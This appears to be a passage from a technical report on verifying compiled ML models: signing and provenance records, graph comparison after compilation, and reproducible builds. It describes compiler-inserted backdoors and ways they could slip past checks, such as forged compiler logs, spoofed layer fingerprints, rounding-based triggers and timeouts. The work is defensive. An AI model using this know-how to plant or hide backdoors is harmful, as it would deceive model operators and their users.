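1. The signing program creates a key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, with a token from a login service such as GitHub's. The token identifies the person or the automated workflow.
2. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for 10 minutes.
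3. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. It records the digest, signature and certificate in Rekor, a transparency log. A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect later alterations.

A user may verify the model months after the certificate has expired, so the verifier checks that the log recorded the signature during the 10 minutes when the certificate was valid.

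Such a log makes alterations detectable by arranging its entries in a tree of digests. It hashes neighbouring entries together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one digest, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that one entry is among a billion, the log supplies only about 30 digests, because 2^30 is roughly 1.07 billion. The verifier combines them with the entry's own digest and checks that the result equals the root signed by the log operator.

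The verifier must also specify the expected signer, or anyone with a GitHub account could alter a model, sign it and pass verification. IBM, which calls its model signing experimental, tells users to require the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com from IBM's login service. For an automated workflow, the identity can include the repository, the workflow file and the branch. A policy can then accept models from the release workflow on the main branch and reject those from a developer's experiment.

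Short-lived certificates remove the long-lived secret but add services that users must trust. Sigstore's *Threat Model* considers what happens if an attacker takes over the certificate authority, the log, the login service or a single account. It advises signers to protect their accounts with two-factor authentication and watch the log for unexpected uses of their identities. Sigstore's *Security model* adds that the log's operator could forge a timestamp fairly easily over a short period, and that long-term trust depends on someone monitoring the log. OMS accepts both short-lived certificates and long-lived keys. A long-lived key may suit a closed network that can't reach Sigstore's public services, especially if the key is held in a hardware device that prevents copying.

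### Recording the build

The in-toto project, whose tools check the steps of a software supply chain, defines a common format for signed statements about files. Each statement has a subject, which lists the files' digests, and a predicate, which contains facts about the files. A separate field gives the predicate's type, which determines how software reads it. OMS stores its manifest in such a statement, and SLSA defines another predicate type for build provenance.

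SLSA also grades how far a user can rely on the provenance. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A provenance statement exists, possibly unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from the wrong source version |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the statement | Against tampering after the build |
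| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

At L3, a malicious export script could still produce a bad model, but it could not forge the record of which script ran. The levels fit poorly with servers that compile a model when they first start, as vLLM's normally do. That compilation usually leaves no provenance and so stays at L0, which SLSA intends for development and test builds that run on the machine that made them. To reach a higher level, the operator would have to compile on a build platform and ship the result. SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of the specification in November 2025, adding a track for source code. Tracks for the build environment and dependencies were still in development.

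SLSA's provenance format has no field specifically for a compiler's version, its pass list (the rewriting steps it ran, in order) or the digest of an IR. All three can go into general fields:

| Fact about the compilation | Where it can go | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler version | `resolvedDependencies`, with the digest of the compiler package or its container image | The list need not be complete, even at L3 |
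| Flags and pass list chosen by the developer | A configuration file kept with the source, whose digest goes in `resolvedDependencies`; otherwise `externalParameters` | Verifiers must check every external parameter |
| Passes chosen by the compiler itself | `byproducts`, as the digest of a build log | Intended for debugging and incident response |
| IR digest | `byproducts`, with a name for each IR | SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file |

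A provenance record can meet L3 without mentioning the compiler, so a team worried about an attack like *ImpNet* should write its own policy to reject any provenance that lacks the compiler's digest. ONNX, another build dependency, publishes its Python packages with Sigstore attestations, which let users confirm that the project's own workflow built them.

A gate that depends on IR digests probably needs a new predicate type. Each lowering would produce a statement with the digests of the graph before and after, the compiler's digest and the result of the comparison. The in-toto project maintains a set of vetted predicate types, but its framework also supports others.

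An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components, training datasets, base models and software dependencies. When researchers find a flaw in one version of a compiler, an operator can search these inventories for affected models. CycloneDX, a common format for them, can list the compiler as a component with a version and a digest. But a pass list or an IR digest would have to go into free-form properties, which two organisations may well name differently.

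In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing project's GitHub page, ralphbean argues that the model's signature should not cover these other records. Security scans and audits continue after release, and if the signature covered a file to which people add new statements about the model, the first addition would invalidate it. Instead, each statement would carry its own signature and refer to one digest for the whole model, computed from the manifest. However, someone could then delete an unfavourable scan report without invalidating the model's signature, and a user would notice only if their policy required the report.

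### Turning records into release decisions

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, a provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim can cover anything else, such as a test score. Each ends with "as attested by identity A", because the user first decides whether to trust A. If A's claim turns out to be false, the user can stop trusting A.

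The guidance then describes three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation signs each model as a single object. At the second, it links signatures so that a compressed model, for instance, refers to the original. At the third, it records the whole development process in a form that software can check against a policy. A compiled model needs at least the second level because compiling creates new files. The signing library does not yet support signed provenance, which CoSAI lists as an aim for future releases.

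CoSAI overstates some benefits of signing. It writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only for users who verify the signature. It also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", but a signature offers no such protection, and signing a harmful model makes it easier to prove where the model came from.

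*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a more detailed design for a gate. The design binds claims about training and release to an artifact's digest, so that nobody can attach a favourable report to a different file. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs. Release claims cover the file format, any embedded code, scan results, test results and the permissions the model needs. The gate verifies the evidence, then allows, blocks or quarantines the model.

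In one example, a team downloads a model with no signer identity, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the team can load the model in an isolated test environment and it tries to contact the internet, the gate blocks the model.

The proposal includes hardware driver and toolchain versions among the training claims, but it does not compare graphs before and after compilation. It is a four-page position paper and has no experimental results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how much delay the gate adds, how often it stops harmless models and whether its records help people decide what to do. The rate at which it stops harmless models could determine whether teams keep it switched on, since many models on public hubs lack signed provenance.

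### What a valid signature proves

*ImpNet* objects that a valid signature ties the unchanged files only to someone with access to the key or, with Sigstore, to the signing identity. NVIDIA says of its agent skill folders that "signing does not prove a skill is safe", and signing doesn't prove that a model is safe either.

A signature can reveal only changes made after signing, so it would not expose a fake layer that an attacker added to the model earlier. C2PA, a group that develops signed records of where media files come from, discusses fake-layer attacks in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so its signature would also cover a branch inserted during any of those stages. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends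 and again at publication. With both signatures, a user can see whether the weights changed in between. If the developer compressed or compiled the model between signings, however, the digests will differ for a legitimate reason, which somebody has to explain.

An attacker can also exploit an old signature. Suppose a publisher releases a model with a compiler fault and replaces it a week later. The faulty version still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controls a download site can keep serving it. To avoid the faulty version, the user has to check the digest or version as well as the signer.

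Provenance statements have a similar weakness, because the build platform writes the record. SLSA's model assumes that the user trusts the platform to run the build faithfully and describe it accurately, but an attacker who controls the platform can build one thing and record another. Attestable builds, which run inside protected hardware, aim to reduce the need for this trust. Even if a trustworthy platform accurately records the digest of a corrupt compiler, the record is of little help unless someone already knows that the compiler is bad. None of these records shows which model produced a particular answer, though an Internet-Draft by Sharif would extend signing to individual outputs.

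### Stolen keys and compromised workflows

An attacker who steals a long-lived key can sign altered models on any computer until users stop accepting the key. If verifiers also require an entry in a transparency log, the attacker has to leave public evidence. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model in the company's name. If someone were monitoring the log, the company would see an entry for a model it never released.

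Monitoring is much less useful against a compromised workflow. If an attacker alters the compile step of a scheduled release, the pipeline signs the result as usual, and the log shows only the expected entry. The SolarWinds attack was on the build, although CoSAI cites it as a case of leaked signing keys. The company's normal process signed the result, so ten-minute certificates would not have stopped the attack.

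*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes two systems that assume some part of the infrastructure is already compromised. One of them, The Update Framework (TUF), limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing signing among four roles. The root role determines which keys are valid, the targets role signs the list of files and digests, the snapshot role identifies the current version of that list, and the timestamp role confirms at short intervals that it is still current. Only the timestamp key has to stay online. An attacker who steals it can confirm the existing list but cannot add a model. Rising version numbers prevent a return to an older release, and expiring timestamps expose a server that withholds updates. A team that releases models automatically may want the targets key online too, which would give up much of this protection.

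The other system, in-toto's layouts, addresses compromised workflows. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the permitted steps, the key for each step and the rules that connect the steps. Each step produces a signed record of the digests of its inputs and outputs. For a compiled model, the layout could require that the compiler's input match the graph from the export step and that the package contain exactly the files from the compiler. Editing the compiled file before packaging would break the second rule.

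Nesbitt applies the idea to earlier attacks. In the xz case, a maintainer of a widely used compression library added a backdoor to the release archive that was not in the public source repository. A rule requiring the archive to match the tagged source would have caught the backdoor, and a similar rule would have caught the malicious file in the Codecov case. The SolarWinds attack is harder to catch, because the compromised build server would have held a valid key for its step. The layout can require two independent builders to produce identical output, so an attacker would have to compromise both. For a model, that rule is practical only if compilation is reproducible. The key that signs the layout also needs protection, because whoever holds it can rewrite the rules.

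## Formal comparison of a model's graph before and after compilation

Intermediate representation (IR) differencing checks whether a model still computes the same thing after a compilation step by requiring an explanation for every difference between its graph before and after that step. Signed build records cannot establish this, because they only identify the graph that entered the compiler and the file that came out. Most differences are harmless, since compilers are designed to change the graph, but it is difficult to explain the harmless ones automatically without also accepting a backdoor.

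### The comparison, step by step

A comparison tool takes two graphs and works through five steps:

1. It exports both graphs to one format, ideally with a program that shares no code with the compiler.
2. It puts both graphs in a standard form. Compilers rename values and reorder independent operations, so the tool renumbers the values, sorts the operations and ignores comments.
3. It matches the inputs and weights of the two graphs, then works forwards. Two nodes match if they perform the same operation, with the same settings, on inputs that already match.
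4. Where nodes do not match, it applies rewrite rules from a list of permitted changes, such as a / 1 = a, and tries again.
5. It reports the nodes that remain unmatched although all their inputs match. These are the places where the graphs first diverge.

Even the weights may need a rewrite before they match. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an early language model. Hugging Face's Transformers library stores one of GPT-2's weight matrices with rows and columns swapped relative to vLLM's copy. The paper's tool, EMERGE, detects the swap by comparing the loaded values.

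The small network that TVM compiled in Chen and colleagues' experiments makes a good example. The original computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, and the compiled version computes 0.1x + 0.2. A plain diff flags almost everything. The multiplications match, but one graph adds 0.3 where the other adds 0.2, and the subtraction, square root and division have no counterpart. Four rules reconcile the two graphs:

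| Rule | Original graph after applying it |
|---|---|
| √1 = 1 | ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / 1 |
| a / 1 = a | (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 |
| (a + b) − c = a + (b − c) | 0.1x + (0.3 − 0.1) |
| Calculate constants in advance | 0.1x + 0.2 |

Suppose a corrupt compiler instead produced a graph that returns 7 when x is 42 and 0.1x + 0.2 otherwise. The same four rules would match everything except the test for 42, the constant 7 and the operation that chooses between the two results. No correct rule could remove these parts, because the original graph returns 4.4 at x = 42. The attacker could disguise the branch as ordinary arithmetic, but the graphs would still return different values at 42. If all its rules are correct, a comparison tool therefore doesn't need a description of what backdoors look like.

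A team can run the comparison once, between the exported graph and the last IR, or after every lowering. A single comparison needs only two graphs and covers everything the compiler did between them, but after dozens of rewrites the graphs may differ so much that the tool cannot prove them equivalent. Comparing after every lowering keeps each difference small, so the tool needs fewer rules and a failure can be traced to one step. But the tool must then be able to read all of the compiler's IRs. The team must also record digests showing that each step started from the exact graph that passed the previous comparison. Otherwise, an attacker could change the graph between two steps.

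Batch Isolation Checker analyses a single finished ONNX graph and proves that users who share a batch cannot affect one another. Childress and colleagues cite it as already attaching the proofs they propose for each lowering, but it proves a different property. Attaching a proof to every lowering of a production compiler remains a proposal.

### Equality saturation and solvers

The order in which rewrite rules are applied matters. If a tool replaces each expression with its rewritten form, an early rewrite can destroy the pattern that a later rule needs. Equality saturation avoids this problem by keeping both the old and new forms. *HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the data structure it uses, the e-graph, which groups equivalent expressions into classes. When a rule applies, the tool adds the new form to the same class as the old one. It continues until no rule adds anything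 new or it reaches a time or memory limit.

To compare two models, the tool loads both graphs into one e-graph. In the example above, (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 and 0.1x + 0.2 start in separate classes, and the third and fourth rules merge them. Any later operation that uses one expression now matches the same operation using the other, so a match near the input can spread through the rest of the graph. If the final outputs end up in the same class, the graphs are equivalent. An e-graph can hold an exponential number of forms in linear space because expressions share their common parts.

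The other method uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories). The tool asks the solver for an input on which the two graphs disagree:

Find x such that ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 ≠ 0.1x + 0.2

No real number satisfies this, and by establishing that, the solver proves the graphs equivalent for every x. Given the corrupt version, the solver would return x = 42, which is the trigger. Realistic triggers can be much harder to find. Childress and colleagues mention backdoors with encrypted triggers, and a solver would probably run out of time on these. The model would still fail the check, because the solver would not have proved the graphs equivalent.

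Solvers are powerful but slow on large graphs, and equality saturation can find only the equivalences its rules cover, so several tools combine them. HEC, for instance, uses equality saturation for the comparison and calls a solver only to confirm that the conditions of certain rules hold.

### Models with hundreds of billions of parameters

Software that splits a large model across many processors has to rewrite the model's graph substantially. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou et al., 2025) presents Scalify, which uses equality saturation to compare the single-device graph with the multi-device graph.

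Suppose one output of a layer is 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70. One processor adds the first two products and gets 17, and another adds the last two and gets 53. Scalify records both as partial results, and its rules produce a complete result only where the graph adds them together. If the software leaves out that addition, Scalify flags the next operation because it receives a partial result where the original had a complete one.

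Loading a whole model into one e-graph is impractical. Scalify ran out of resources on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, when it did not divide the graph. It therefore cuts the graph at layer boundaries, checks several parts in parallel and reuses its result when a later layer has the same structure. Zulkifli and colleagues generated graphs for 32 processor cores and checked them on a computer with a six-core processor and 16 GB of memory.

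| Model | Layers | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1 min 40 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 2 min 37 s |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 1 min 52 s |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 56 | 3 min 1 s |

The comparison took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per layer for the Llama models, whatever their size. Larger arrays and more processor cores made no difference either, because the number of nodes in the graph stayed about the same. Mixtral took longer because it divides its layers among specialised sub-networks, which adds nodes.

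These times are compatible with Childress and colleagues' warning that formal verifiers time out or become too imprecise beyond about 10 million parameters. Those verifiers have to prove how a network with particular weights behaves across a range of inputs. Comparing graphs is easier because it only requires a proof that both graphs use the weights in the same way, whatever the weights are.

Zulkifli and colleagues also recreated 19 bugs from several machine-learning systems. Scalify detected 17 of them in under a minute, and located the faulty instruction in ten cases and the faulty function or data structure in seven. The two it missed arose outside graph compilation. Scalify also found five previously unknown bugs in two Amazon frameworks. In two of the five, an operation that rearranges arrays put numbers in the wrong positions, which is easy to overlook because the array still has the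 expected shape.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies a solver to a similar problem in training. It verified the plans for splitting the training of Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) across processors. TrainVerify divides the graph into stages that it can check in parallel, and it shrinks the arrays so that the solver can handle them. Zulkifli and colleagues, who developed the rival tool Scalify, write that TrainVerify still takes days for the 405-billion-parameter model. However, they tested Scalify only on graphs for running a model, which lack the extra computations of training. A more practical obstacle may be that TrainVerify needs a record of how each piece of a split array relates to the original, which many production frameworks do not keep.

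EMERGE compares models that developers have written twice, such as a reference version in the Transformers library and a faster version in vLLM built from different operations. Nobody has a complete list of rules connecting the two, so EMERGE proposes its own. It runs both versions on the same input, looks for intermediate results that agree to within a tolerance of 0.01, and constructs a rule that would explain the agreement. It then tries to prove the rule with a solver before using it. If the rule involves a fused kernel whose contents the solver cannot analyze, EMERGE tests the rule on random inputs instead.

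Verification took between 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 and 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. EMERGE detected 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new ones, which developers confirmed. Three of the new bugs involved a setting that scales attention scores in GPT-2 and related models. Transformers silently ignored the setting in one case, and vLLM did so in the other two. Zhan and colleagues write that EMERGE confirmed "full functional equivalence" for the correct pairs, but that claim is too strong because some of the rules had only passed random tests.

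### Proving the rules and checking the loops

One wrong rewrite rule can make two different graphs appear equivalent. The algebraic simplifier in XLA, Google's compiler, has hundreds of these rules, and XLA's developers rely on unit tests to check them. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu et al., 2025) proves such rules correct for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions.

Their example of why this matters concerns two ways to shrink an array. One keeps the first half along each dimension, and the other keeps every second element. Both then set to zero every element that is not in the first position along any dimension. For the list 5, 6, 7, 8, both give 5, 0, so a rule that swaps them looks correct. For a 4 × 4 table containing the numbers 1 to 16 in order, the results differ:

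| Method | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first half | 1, 2 | 5, 0 |
| Keep every second element | 1, 3 | 9, 0 |

A compiler's rule for rewriting a graph can be correct for lists, which are one-dimensional tensors, but wrong for tensors with more dimensions. TensorRight avoids checking infinitely many cases by calculating, for each rule, a number of dimensions high enough that a rule proven up to that number holds for any number. A solver then proves every case up to that number.

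Arora and colleagues took 175 rules from XLA. They could express 121 in TensorRight's language and proved 115, almost all within a second each. They also proved a broader version of a padding rule that XLA's developers had restricted with the comment "we cowardly refuse to think about it". The language cannot express operations that depend on how an array is laid out in memory, such as reshape, and Scalify found some of its bugs in operations of this kind. Each proof covers only the researchers' version of a rule, so XLA's own code for that rule could still contain a mistake or a backdoor.

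Compilers rewrite loops at a level closer to the hardware, and HEC checks these rewrites in the MLIR compiler framework. It found two kinds of error in mlir-opt, MLIR's standard optimisation tool. One involved unrolling, which repeats the body of a loop so that the program makes fewer passes. When n is 5, a loop from n + 10 to 2n should not run, because it would start at 15 and end at 10, but the unrolled version ran once.

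The other error came from merging two loops. The first copied each element of a list into the next position, and the second added 1 to every element after the first. For a four-element list starting with 5, the correct result is 5, 6, 6, 6. The merged loop added 1 before making the next copy and produced 5, 6, 7, 8. Either error could corrupt a model's output without causing a crash.

HEC checked most of these loop rewrites in under a minute. Checks could take much longer when one unrolled loop was inside another. Most of those finished within 20 minutes, but some exceeded the time limit. The largest test, on 108,012 lines of code generated for the purpose, took about 38 minutes. The other tests used small numerical programs, only one of which came from a neural network, so the results are limited evidence of how HEC would perform on a complete language model.

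### Proving that users in a batch stay separate

Küchler and colleagues built Batch Isolation Checker in response to their own attack, in which an altered model passes data between users in the same batch. The checker examines a single graph without needing an original for comparison, so it can find a leak that was there from the start.

The checker numbers the users in a batch and follows their data through the graph. Each value carries a label with the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, the checker keeps the lower minimum and the higher maximum:

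(a, b) combined with (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

The weights belong to no user and carry the label (+∞, −∞), which leaves any other label unchanged. User 1's input therefore keeps the label (1, 1) after multiplication by the weights. If the graph then mixes it with data from user 3, the label becomes (1, 3), whose two different numbers show the mixture. Later operations cannot remove this difference, because they can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum. If every output carries only its owner's number, no other user's data can have affected it, whatever the inputs were. The proof does not cover indirect leaks, such as differences in response time.

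Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face's ONNX community. It proved 361 free of leaks and found leaks in 269. It reached neither result for the other 1,050, presumably because they did not use batches or the checker could not handle them. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check.

All 269 leaks came from one standard operation, which converts each number to a single byte by dividing the range of values into 255 equal steps. It measures that range across the whole batch. If all the values lie between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.008. If another user's input produces a 9, each step grows to about 0.039, and everyone's values are rounded five times as coarsely. Küchler and colleagues think this leak would be hard to exploit, and nobody seems to have planted it. The result shows that a tool for detecting backdoors will also find ordinary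 design flaws, which someone then has to assess.

Each proof holds for one fixed set of input dimensions. An attacker could write a backdoor that activates only for batches of another size, so operators would have to check every version they deploy. The checker also cannot handle models whose array sizes depend on the data.

### Proof and testing on sampled inputs

Teams can also run both versions of a model on sample inputs and compare the results. *AdNanny* (2026), which describes a language model for advertising tasks, gives a typical example. Its developers had to reimplement DeepSeek's models in different training software, so they aligned the numerical behaviour of each operator with the Hugging Face version and then compared benchmark scores. The two implementations scored 86.62 and 87.26 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, and 88.67 and 88.43 percent on MMLU, a test of general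 knowledge.

Scores this close are good evidence against an ordinary mistake, which would probably affect many questions, but they could easily miss a backdoor, which has no effect until its trigger appears. If two graphs disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of finding it, a tester needs about 3/p tests. The text trigger in *ImpNet* was one of roughly 4.8 million possibilities, so even a tester who knew what kind of trigger to try would need over 14 million tests for that chance of finding it. No practical number of random tests would find the image trigger.

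The poster for *TrainVerify* adds that rounding noise obscures small errors, and that the largest models do not fit on one processor, so there may be no simple version to test against. Partial coverage can also mislead. EMERGE missed three known bugs, and two of them were behind branches that the test inputs never activated, where a backdoor would also be.

Testing has an important advantage over proof because it runs the actual program, including its rounding and machine code, whereas a proof applies to a mathematical description of the program. A release pipeline could use proof to look for added branches and testing to look for errors below the graph level.

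### What can pass a successful comparison

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they would not detect DcL-BD, an attack that uses an uncompromised compiler's rounding to activate a backdoor. EMERGE would also miss it, because the differences Chen and colleagues measured between original and compiled models were under a millionth, thousands of times smaller than EMERGE's tolerance.

Deliberate rounding, such as storing weights in one byte instead of two, changes what the model computes, so no correct rule can make the graphs equal. A tool could instead round the original weights itself, check that the results match the compiler's, and compare the rest of the graph as usual.

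Correct graphs can also fail the check. The list of rules may lack one that is needed, the tool may reach its time limit, or the explanation for a difference may cross a boundary where Scalify divided the graph. Zulkifli and colleagues describe Scalify as sound but not complete, meaning that the graphs it verifies are guaranteed to be correct but it cannot verify every correct graph. An unmatched node is therefore a reason to investigate, and false alarms are one drawback of putting the check in a pipeline. Soundness also depends on the rules being correct, which Yin and colleagues assume for all of HEC's built-in rules and patterns.

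The comparison won't detect a backdoor already present in the source graph, because the compiled graph will contain it too. Scalify has a related weakness, because the same software generates both of the graphs it compares. A compiler that adds an identical branch to every model, as the one in *ImpNet* did, could add it to both graphs, and they would still match. Scalify's method is useful against such a compiler only if different software generates one of the graphs.

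The graph also does not show what happens inside each operation. A node labelled "attention" may call a kernel from a chip manufacturer, and the comparison is valid only if two nodes with the same label and inputs give the same result. Childress and colleagues list an attack that replaces a standard operation with a modified version containing a trigger, which would leave the graph unchanged. To detect the swap, a team would also have to record a digest of every kernel.

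### Recovering a graph from a running system

Sometimes an investigator has the deployed system but no exported graph. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues) presents ZEN, which reconstructs a model from a copy of the computer's memory. Encrypting the model file does not prevent this, because the program has to decrypt the model before using it.

ZEN recovers the weights, the graph and the Python code that implements each layer. It then searches a library of well-known models for the most similar one and lists the differences. In the researchers' example, a drone's vision model had 34 layers and 9.3 million weights. ZEN identified 342 of the 59,054 functions in the memory copy as belonging to the model. It recognised the model as a variant of YOLOv5, a public object detector, with nine added classes, eight added functions and three changed functions. An investigator could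 start by reading the added and changed code.

In tests on 21 types of model, including Llama 3, ZEN identified the correct base model every time, even when developers had customised up to 83.3 percent of it. ZEN matches models by similarity scores, so it can direct an investigator to suspicious code but cannot prove two models equivalent. It also assumes a Python-based system and unencrypted memory. Trusted execution environments often encrypt memory to stop the operator from reading it, which would also stop ZEN. An operator who runs models in such hardware would need to record the graph before loading it.

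### Using the tools against an attacker

Apart from Batch Isolation Checker, the comparison tools were designed to catch accidental errors, so their developers could reasonably rely on information from the compiler. Scalify modifies the compiler to log how it splits each array, then uses that log to match the inputs of the two graphs. EMERGE captures its graphs with TorchDynamo, which is part of PyTorch's compiler. A compromised compiler could supply a false log or a graph that omits the tampering. To guard against this, the team would need an independent program to extract the graph, and a digest linking that graph to the file the compiler later builds.

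EMERGE's ability to invent rules is useful for debugging but dangerous when an attacker may have altered the graph. If an attacker added a branch that did not change the results on ordinary inputs, EMERGE might propose a rule that treats the graphs with and without the branch as equal. A solver could reject the rule, but if the branch contained an operation that the solver could not model, the rule would go to random testing and would probably pass. Zhan and colleagues did not test EMERGE against attackers. A safer tool would use a fixed list of rules, prove as many as possible with a system such as TensorRight, and require a person to approve any addition.

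Scalify saves time by reusing its result for any layer with the same fingerprint as an earlier one. If an attacker could give an altered layer the fingerprint of a clean one, Scalify would skip it, so a security tool should compute the fingerprint with a cryptographic hash of everything in the layer. An attacker might also make a graph so complicated that the checker times out. A debugging tool can report the timeout and continue, but a release gate would have to treat it as a failure.

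These changes would make it much harder to hide a branch in any IR that the comparison covers, but they would not protect the final step, when the compiler turns the last IR into machine code. To check that step, a team can rebuild the file, preferably with an independently obtained copy of the compiler, and see whether the bytes match.

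## Experiments on building the same compiled model twice

A test of whether a build is reproducible has three steps:

1. The developer publishes a digest for every input: the weights, the exported graph, the compiler, its libraries and its settings. For many compiled models, the type of graphics processor (GPU) is an input too.
2. Two builders who share no machines or administrators each build the file from those inputs.
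3. They compare the digests of their results.

If the digests of the two builds match, nobody tampered with just one of them. If they differ, the cause may be an attack or something harmless such as a timestamp, and the digests can't show which. Comparing them is therefore useful only after someone has removed the harmless variation.

Making software builds reproducible can take years. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, report that Debian, a Linux distribution, needed 12 years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of Debian packages that did not rebuild identically fell from 6.1 percent in the 2017 release to 2.0 percent in the 2023 one. Developers then have to keep builds reproducible, because one dependency that varies can make everything built from it vary. Users also gain little security unless independent builders keep repeating the builds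 and comparing the results.

### Containers, compiled models and weights

A team might try to rebuild the container, the compiled model or the weights in a model release. Rebuilding one successfully proves little about the others. For example, a container recipe often copies in the weights and the compiled model without rebuilding them, so two builders can produce identical containers that include the same sabotaged file.

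Even containers rarely rebuild identically. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building a container image. Only 56 percent produced an image, and just 2.7 percent of those, or about 30, produced the same image twice. Changing the settings of the build infrastructure raised the share by 18.6 percentage points, but 78.7 percent still differed. Apart from timestamps, the main causes were developers' choices, such as leaving caches and logs in the image or requesting the latest version of a library instead of a specific one.

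*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026), by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, distinguishes images with identical bytes from images that work the same way. Two images that differ only in a log file would meet only the weaker standard. But a server's attestation compares digests, so it requires identical bytes.

### Why two compilations differ

Some of the variation in compiled models has ordinary causes, such as internal names that the compiler generates differently on each run. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes compiling one source file twice with nvcc, NVIDIA's compiler for GPU code, and getting two different SHA-256 digests. The compiler had put a different number in a variable's internal name each time, first 37308 and then 37378. Reproducible Builds, a project that collects remedies for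 differences between builds, recommends setting a fixed seed wherever a compiler generates random identifiers. NVIDIA lists a seed option for nvcc, which may prevent the difference here.

Digital signatures are harder to reproduce because common signing algorithms need an unpredictable random value, and making it predictable can expose the private key. The Linux kernel's *Reproducible builds* guide recommends creating the signatures separately, publishing them with the source and attaching them in a second build. OMS model signatures avoid the problem because they are stored in a separate file.

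A larger source of variation affects only compilers that tune a program for speed. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* explains that the TensorRT builder times the available kernels for each layer on the GPU and keeps the fastest. By default, it runs each candidate at least four times and takes the average. If two kernels take 50.1 and 50.2 microseconds, a slight change in the processor's clock speed can reverse their order, and the next build will contain different machine code.

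The chance that two builds differ grows with the number of tuned layers. Suppose a model has 40 tuned layers and each has a 2 percent chance of getting a different kernel in the second build. The chance that at least one differs is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent.

In *Converting an .etlt to .engine Is deterministic?*, another post on NVIDIA's forum, a user ran one conversion command several times and got TensorRT files of different sizes. A respondent first said the converter should be deterministic, but after checking wrote that it was not and that the result was normal.

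| Cause of variation | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps in files and archives | Use one fixed date | Engineering time |
| Files in an unspecified order | Sort them | Engineering time |
| Random identifiers and temporary paths | Fix the seed and the build directory | Engineering time |
| Signatures made during the build | Create them separately and attach them later | A second build step |
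| Parallel compilations that disturb each other's timings | Run one at a time on each GPU | Longer builds or more GPUs |
| Kernels chosen by timing | Reuse saved choices | A cache to protect and renew |
| Kernels chosen by timing, with no saved choices | Turn timing off | Possibly a slower model |
| Code specific to one type of GPU | Build on that type, or allow only widely compatible kernels | Extra hardware, or possibly a slower model |

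TensorRT supports the last remedy. NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics* describes a setting that produces one file for all GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards. With this setting, the compiler leaves out any kernel that needs a particular chip's instructions or more shared memory than some of the chips have. NVIDIA warns that the compiled model may run slower but gives no figure.

### Measurements for current compilers

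Nobody seems to have published how often TensorRT, XLA, TVM or torch.compile produces an identical file on a second build. The available experiments measure the choice of kernels or the model's outputs instead.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) comes closest to such an experiment. The researchers imitated the tuner in Triton, the language torch.compile uses for GPU kernels. They gave their version 72 candidates to choose from and ran it on nine array shapes and three types of GPU. When they repeated the search three times on one machine with an NVIDIA A100, the winner changed for one of the nine shapes. The same candidate won on all three types of GPU for only three shapes.

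The outputs varied much less. In one group of tests, the 72 candidates produced only four distinct results. The tuned kernels gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs for seven of the nine shapes, although the tuner had chosen the same kernel on all three for only three shapes. Two compiled files can therefore have different digests and compute exactly the same numbers. When the researchers fixed one configuration instead of tuning, the results matched for all nine shapes.

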